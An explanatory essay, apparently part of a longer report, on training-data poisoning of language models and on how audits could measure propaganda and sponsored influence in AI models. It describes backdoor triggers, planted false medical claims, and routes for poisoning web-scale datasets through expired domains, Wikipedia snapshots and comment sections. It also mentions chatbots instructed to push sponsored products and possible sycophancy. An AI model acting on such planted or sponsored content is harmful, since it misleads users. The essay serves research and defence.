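In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment that used text written to mislead a model, unlike the text in the state media studies, which governments wrote for people to read. Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health added false medical documents to a training set, trained language models on it, and compared them with models trained on clean data. When only 0.001% of the data was false, the models gave harmful medical answers more often but did as well as the clean-data models on standard tests.

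### One word in 100,000

The researchers altered the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. TechSpot reported that they had AI write the misinformation, which covered fields including general medicine and neurosurgery. One example, according to NYU Langone, was an invented paper on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

Clinicians then judged whether passages written by the models could cause harm, without knowing which model had written each one. This test was more realistic than most, because studies of planted facts usually check only whether a model repeats the altered fact, as Tian and Rizoiu (2026) point out in *Misinformation Without Triggers*.

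A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%. That could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If clean models gave harmful answers to 20% of the prompts, the poisoned ones would have done so for about 21% in the first case and 24.8% in the second. Either increase is modest, but it could still hurt many people if millions ask the model for medical advice.

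### Why standard tests missed it

A benchmark covers many subjects, so most of its questions have nothing to do with the planted claims. If five of 1,000 questions concern the altered topics, getting all five wrong lowers the score by only half a percentage point.

Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about capital cities and another on true statements in the same format, then gave both a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. The copy trained on false statements scored only 0.31 percentage points lower than the other, a difference that chance could explain. It scored 4.39 points below the original model, but nearly all of that loss came from the extra training itself, which caused both copies to lose some earlier knowledge.

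Overall quality does suffer when enough of the data is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss roughly follows Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its stage of training. A smaller poisoned share causes a smaller loss, so a general test is unlikely to reveal a small amount of misinformation on one subject.

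### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a checker to catch harmful answers. It compares an answer's claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. If an assistant says that glucosamine treats joint pain, for example, the checker looks for that link in the graph. NYU Langone reports that the checker works with any model, in nearly real time and on ordinary computers.

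In a simulation, the checker caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall). The review gives a precision of 81.3% and an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*, of 85.7%. These figures don't quite fit together, since

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 86.3%.

A precision of 80.3% would give 85.7%, so the review may contain a typing error.

About one in five of the checker's alarms was false, and the proportion would be higher if harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation. If half of the simulated answers were harmful, the checker must have flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, false alarms would outnumber real ones by more than 20 to one. The checker also needs an up-to-date graph, because it could flag a recent discovery missing from the graph as misinformation.

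### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned documents in training data can matter more than their share of it (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

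The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase above 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models had seen over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect.

If *n* documents average *L* tokens and the whole training set contains *T*, the documents make up a share

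*p* = *nL*/*T*.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares a fixed number of documents with a fixed percentage of the training data, for models trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
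| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

For the largest model, 250 documents were enough. If success required a fixed percentage, the 0.0035% that worked on the smallest model would have meant about 5,400 documents for the largest. A rate of 0.001% would be 71 documents for the smallest model, fewer than the 100 that failed, and 1,548 for the largest, about six times the 250 that worked.

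The 0.001% figure from the medical experiment is therefore hard to apply to other models. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of this length. If the damage depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training set, far fewer might do as much.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the number isn't perfectly constant. It fine-tuned models (gave finished models further training) to answer a particular person in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones eventually weakened the effect. With 1,500, the rate of German answers peaked at between 42% and 62% in each run, even among 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean examples may make little difference only when there are enough poisoned ones.

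### Gibberish is not a false belief

Souly and colleagues trained models to output gibberish in response to a trigger, not to repeat a false claim, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents could make an assistant recommend the wrong drug. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Almost nothing else in the training data mentions the trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. A false claim about a well-known vaccine, by contrast, is contradicted by a great deal of accurate text. If the training data contains 100,000 accurate articles about the vaccine, 250 false ones make up 0.25% of the total, but they would make up 93% if the subject were an obscure supplement with only 20 accurate articles.

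For facts, the share of false statements does seem to matter. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four small models on statements about 52 items, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false, they did so 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. According to the paper's summary, false shares of 50–100% flip over 55% of responses, but its detailed results support this only at 90% or more.

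These percentages are shares of the statements about each fact, not of the whole training set. Someone planting false documents could therefore reach a high share with few documents where little else has been written about a fact.

Repeating one consistent falsehood may also mislead a model more than many unrelated errors would. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), the training data included each problem once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The models gave correct answers about 5 percentage points more weight than an even split would imply, but about 7 points less than an even split when the wrong answers followed a pattern they could learn. An organized campaign can repeat the same false claim consistently, which ordinary mistakes tend not to do.

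### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

In both the medical experiment and the 250-document study, researchers put text directly into a training set, but outsiders would first have to find a way to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this was possible. They studied ten image datasets distributed only as lists of web addresses, from which developers downloaded the images. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone who bought them could change what developers received. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

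The researchers also found that outsiders could predict when Wikipedia would copy its articles for reuse, so a false edit could enter the permanent copy before volunteers removed it. They knew of no real attacks of either kind. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted checks to detect changed files.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. The effect on a training set depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for an early version of the open model OLMo, so the altered text would have been about 0.28% of the total. In the newer Dolma 3 collection, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, which would reduce the altered share to about 0.004%. The OLMo figures are shares of text and the Dolma 3 figures are shares of documents, so they are only roughly comparable.

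Comment sections offer a wider route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page from Common Crawl would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting any. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality:

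0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match this calculation. The estimate also includes pages without comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments would survive. But some sites may block automated posting, and commercial developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3's public software.

Graf and colleagues combine their estimate with the 250-document result to calculate how many pages an attacker would need. That calculation is doubtful because their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study averaged 1,680 tokens. They also tested another common step, having a model rewrite web pages before training, which removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. False beliefs may be harder to implant than gibberish but more likely to survive data preparation.

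Developers could remove comments before training or flag text that appears in a later copy of a page but not in an earlier one. Either method would also affect honest comments and corrections.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but an earlier experiment tested this for four kinds of poisoning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models to be helpful and safe. Three of the four effects persisted, including a tendency to make false claims without a trigger, such as that California is larger than Texas. A backdoor for bypassing safety training did not persist. The study tested a lower rate, 0.001%, only for making models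 produce gibberish, although it is often cited as showing that this rate is enough for poisoning in general.

Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded much more. They trained models on text favoring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The table shows how far the models' preferences moved towards the promoted company, in percentage points, compared with clean models of the same size.

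| Parameters | Planted share of training data | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction training, the amount of planted text seems to matter too. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% planted text and a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% both saw somewhat under 300,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted similarly, by 11.1 and 9.5 points. Unlike a false claim about a capital city, a claim that one vaccine maker is better than another may have little in the data that directly contradicts it.

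Instruction training removed most of the effect in the larger models. The remaining 2 or 3 points could be noise, since the researchers tested only three pairs of companies. These results came from planted text laid out as chats. Text without chat labels, which is closer to a real comment, had no lasting effect on the largest model even at 0.1%. The two studies used different models and different later training, so it remains unclear whether the effect would last in commercial assistants.

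Simply adding more clean text may not help. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then continued training them on text that didn't mention the affected countries. False answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals restored correct answers, but some models still could not use them. In a game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. After correction, models whose original training had replaced true statements with false ones preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet the rule picked the right city from their answers only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 88.4% for models that had never seen the falsehoods.

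The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, with game accuracy at 82.7% after correction. That mix is closer to the web, where planted text rarely replaces accurate pages. All these models were trained on a high concentration of false statements, so the experiment shows how hard a belief can be to correct but does not show how easily an outsider can implant one.

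### Finding what someone planted

Much of the work on detection involves searching for triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 models with backdoors to test whether a defender who has a model's weights, but not its training data, can recover the trigger. Searching for triggers wouldn't expose a planted belief that affects every user who asks about the subject, because such a belief has no trigger. Filtering the training data isn't a complete defense either, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive it.

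Asking the model about the planted claim can also fail to reveal the damage. In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models learned from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. That many people, 183, had faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

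The trained models produced false claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so an auditor searching for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. When the researchers instead trained models on posts with the correct number but the wrong wording, one answer described the "24 people" as "arrested for arson". A knowledge graph might catch that error, because it records how facts are related, but only if someone had entered the bushfire cases in it.

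## Measuring the two threats on a common scale

Studies of sponsored answers and planted content have produced percentages from a fraction of 1% to nearly 100%. Ranking the threats by these figures would be a mistake, because the figures measure different things. A fair comparison needs five quantities for each threat:

1. how often people ask a question, or use a service, where the distortion could occur (the frequency, *f*)
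2. how often the influence then reaches the model or the user (the exposure rate, *e*)
3. how much more often the answer or the user's choice changes after exposure (the conditional effect, *c*)
4. how often users notice the distortion and ignore the advice (*s*)
5. how much harm each remaining case does (*h*)

The expected harm per question is then

*H* = *f* × *e* × *c* × (1 − *s*) × *h*.

If researchers observe what people choose, the conditional effect they measure already includes the choices of those who noticed something wrong, so *s* should be zero. If they only read the assistant's answers, they have to estimate *s* separately. Asking people whether they noticed isn't enough, because the eBook buyers who saw a warning and labels reported bias more often but bought nearly as many sponsored books.

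### Four percentages with four denominators

The table puts one result from each of four cases into this scheme.

| Case | Result | Share of what | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote eBooks | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | People | Choices after certain exposure (26.8% without the sales pitch) |
| Pravda network | 5.0% supported a false claim | Answers | False answers from any cause |
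| Paid articles in China | 4.5% came from the network | Cited pages | The network's presence among sources |
| One planted comment, Co-STORM agent | 30.7% named the imaginary item | Agent runs | Exposure and effect combined |

These denominators can't be converted into one another without more data. Suppose 100 answers each cite ten different pages, and 45 of the 1,000 pages come from a network of paid accounts. Those 45 pages, 4.5% of the total, could be concentrated in five answers or spread over 45, so anywhere from 5% to 45% of answers could cite the network. An answer can also cite a page without repeating its advice.

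None of the four results includes the frequency. Surveys don't supply it either, because they count people rather than questions. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) found that 38% of respondents in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. Someone who asked one question about football counts as much in that figure as someone who asked fifty about supplements.

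### How the ranking can reverse

An illustrative calculation from two measured effects shows how much the missing frequencies matter. The sales pitch raised the share of people choosing a sponsored eBook by 34.4 percentage points, and text planted on a forum page put a nonexistent compound into 10% of a research agent's reports on supplements. By these percentages, the sales pitch looks more than three times as serious.

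The frequencies are invented. Suppose that of every million questions people ask assistants, 1,000 go to shopping chatbots with a sales instruction, and another 5,000 go to research agents and concern supplements promoted in a planted comment. The last two rows of the table add two more invented assumptions.

| What is compared | Sales pitch | Planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 34.4% | 10% |
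| Cases per million questions | 344 | 500 |
| Changed choices, if one reader in five acts on the report | 344 | 100 |
| Harm, if each compound does ten times the harm of a book | 344 | 1,000 |

The ranking reverses in every row. With equal frequencies, the sales pitch would again produce more cases. The planted comment produces more only if its situation arises more than 3.44 times as often as the sales pitch's (34.4/10). If one reader in five acts on the report, the planted comment changes more choices only if its situation arises more than 17.2 times as often. These break-even ratios are more useful than a ranking because a provider that knew the real frequencies could use them to determine which threat is larger.

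### How often assistants get the news wrong anyway

Some of the false answers in these studies would have occurred without any sponsor or propagandist. The best-known estimate of ordinary error comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%.

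That figure is too broad to use as a rate of false answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included giving no source. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. The overall figure is also an average across assistants that differed widely. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three combined.

The broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, and their journalists were partly judging how assistants had used their own work. But the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. Project teams also rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which was more likely to remove false alarms than to uncover missed errors.

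In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. No later EBU round appears to have replaced these figures, and the EBU was still using them in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). In a separate audit in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting in six regional services (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best systems got more than 90% right when choosing from a list of answers. They lost 11–13% when answering in their own words, which would take a score of 90% down to between 77% and 80%.

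In a third audit, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and reported that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The ordinary error rate in news answers could therefore be below 10% or as high as 90%, depending on the questions and the definition of failure.

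### How often models guess

A narrower baseline is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions in six fields, including health, law and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

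The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate doesn't show how often a user would get a wrong one. The company also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The rest of the table follows from this score and the October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, all questions | Wrong, all questions |
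|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4–5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. In November, the hallucination rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

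These figures are a poor baseline for assistants that search the web because the test is meant to measure the knowledge stored in a model, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains. The test also counts a wrong answer as a hallucination whether the model guessed or confidently repeated a falsehood from a contaminated page in its training data.

### Comparing each answer with its match

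An ordinary error rate can't simply be subtracted from the rate in a study of propaganda or advertising. NewsGuard found false claims in 33.6% of answers about Pravda stories, and the EBU audit found significant inaccuracies in 20% of news answers. The 13.6-point difference is meaningless because the two studies used different questions, assistants, dates and definitions.

To measure a distortion, researchers need a matched answer, which is the answer the same model gives to the same question, with the same settings and at about the same time, but without the suspected influence. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant the same 500 questions about joint pain twice, first supplying a forum thread that includes a planted comment, then supplying the same thread without the comment. The numbers below are invented.

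| | Recommends the product without the comment | Doesn't recommend it without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends it with the comment | 150 | 60 |
| Doesn't recommend it with the comment | 20 | 270 |

With the comment, the assistant recommends the product in 210 of 500 answers (42%), but in 150 of those cases it also does so without the comment. The remaining 60 still overstate the comment's effect, because in another 20 cases the assistant recommends the product only without the comment. A planted advertisement is unlikely to make the assistant stop recommending the product, so those 20 are probably random variation, and similar variation must account for some of the 60. The best estimate of the effect is (60 − 20)/500, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

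Timing matters because models change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between successive OpenAI models. An auditor who asked questions before and after a propaganda campaign could easily mistake a change like that for an effect of the campaign.

The eBook experiment and the test of planted comments had matched comparisons, but the audits of Pravda and of paid articles in China did not. For influences during training, a matched comparison requires a second model trained without them. This was feasible in the study of planted false medical documents, which used small models, but only the developer could do it for a commercial model.

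### Recurring errors in audits

The choice of questions can change a result more than the choice of assistant. In the EBU audit, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers took their questions from real searches, but chose those that the most broadcasters had covered. This selection excluded data voids, whereas the study of paid articles in China used only questions about subjects the network was targeting.

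Asking a few questions many times doesn't make up for this, because answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. If each question has *m* answers and the correlation between them is *r*, the sample contains as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. The EBU audit collected about 90 answers per question. With a correlation of only 0.05, which is an assumption, its 2,709 answers would be worth about 500 independent ones. The margin of error on the 45% would grow from about 2 points to more than 4. Repeating a question is still necessary to find out how much a model's answers vary, but new questions say more about the subject as a whole.

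AI judges cause a different problem. They make large audits affordable, yet even a fairly accurate judge can exaggerate a rare distortion. Suppose 5% of answers are distorted, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It will report a rate of

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%,

almost three times the true figure. Researchers can correct this if people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it passed. With *a* as the share of distorted answers the judge catches and *b* as the share of sound answers it flags, the true rate is (reported rate − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), which here gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The EBU audit avoided the problem by using 271 journalists. Its organizers concede that they would have to rely less on people to repeat the work often.

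An audit may also test something other than the product people use. Researchers often query models through programming interfaces, using their own instructions and settings. Settings alone can change the results greatly. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. The EBU organizers used the consumer apps, but they began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type. Many broadcasters that normally try to block assistants from their sites also lifted those blocks for the test, so the assistants had access to reliable reporting they might otherwise lack.

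Finally, outsiders rarely see the operator's system prompt, the pages an assistant retrieved but didn't cite, or the record of what users asked. They can't tell whether a sales instruction or the model's own preference produced an answer without seeing the prompt, and they have to estimate exposure from citations when they can't see the retrieved pages. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by inspecting the logs under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the provider or a regulator allowed it.

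### Deciding which influence is legitimate

Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful. A user who changes their view of a tax proposal because an assistant explained it accurately is better off. A common scale therefore needs a standard of legitimate influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In these polls, randomly selected citizens give their opinions on policy proposals, read balanced briefings, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their opinions again.

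Hewitt and colleagues treat the average change of opinion in such a poll as a model of how fair discussion changes opinions. In their experiment, 4,088 people in the United States rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The proposals came from four earlier polls. The paper reports 65 proposals, but its table adds up to 63. Of those 63, 34 are about how chatbots should behave.

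Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The pattern was statistically significant for both political and chatbot proposals, but absent among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable.

However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed in the AI conversations, while in the polls it had narrowed by 0.31 points on average. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may contradict people less than a stranger with opposing views would, but they didn't test this.

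The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others. People rated GPT-5's replies lower than those of most other models, but those replies changed their views about as much. Satisfaction ratings may therefore be a poor measure of influence, which is a problem for any provider that relies on users to report distorted answers.

The method would need changes before it could detect sponsors or propagandists. It looks for a pattern across dozens of proposals, so a company could slant answers about the one proposal that affects its profits without changing that pattern much. Researchers would have to examine each proposal separately. Hewitt and colleagues say that departures from the poll deserve particular concern when they benefit the model's developer. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a model that is given a sponsor's instructions,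 or with one that retrieves planted articles, and measure how much further opinions move from the poll result.

Deliberative polls also have limits as a standard. The organizers choose the experts and write the briefings, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant's answer might also differ from a poll's result because the assistant has better information. And deliberative polls don't cover consumer products such as glucosamine or vacuum cleaners. For products, a better standard might be what people choose after reading an independent review, or a choice with a provably worse option, such as the one between two index funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

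### Testing both threats together

Existing categories of error don't necessarily distinguish commercial from hostile influence. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their audit lists problems such as invented sources, an overconfident tone and oversensitivity to the wording of a question, including sycophancy. A newsroom can use these categories to describe a bad answer, but a sales instruction and a planted article could produce the same unsupported claim, which would be put in the same category either way.

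Counts of reported incidents would have a different bias, because people can report only what they notice. A journalist's invented hot-dog championship makes a good story, but a chatbot that describes four rival books a little too flatly probably won't be reported. If people reported half of all planted falsehoods and a tenth of all sales pitches, equal numbers of reports would mean that sales pitches were five times as common.

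None of the four studies in the first table tested both kinds of influence, but a single experiment could. Researchers would ask people to choose a supplement or a savings product with the help of the same assistant, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would use the ordinary assistant. For the second, the system prompt would tell the assistant to favor a product clearly worse than its rivals. For the third, the system prompt would be neutral, but the assistant would retrieve a page containing a planted comment that praises the same product. The researchers would count how many people in each group chose that product, ask afterwards who had noticed anything wrong, and calculate how much worse off the choice left them.

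This would put the conditional effect, the noticing and the harm on one scale, measured per person in every group. Providers would still have to supply the frequencies and exposure rates. They could do so without revealing anyone's conversations by publishing monthly totals, such as the number of conversations under system prompts that name a sponsor and the number of answers that drew on pages a search engine or forum later removed as spam. The second total would be a minimum, since it would miss planted comments that nobody has caught.
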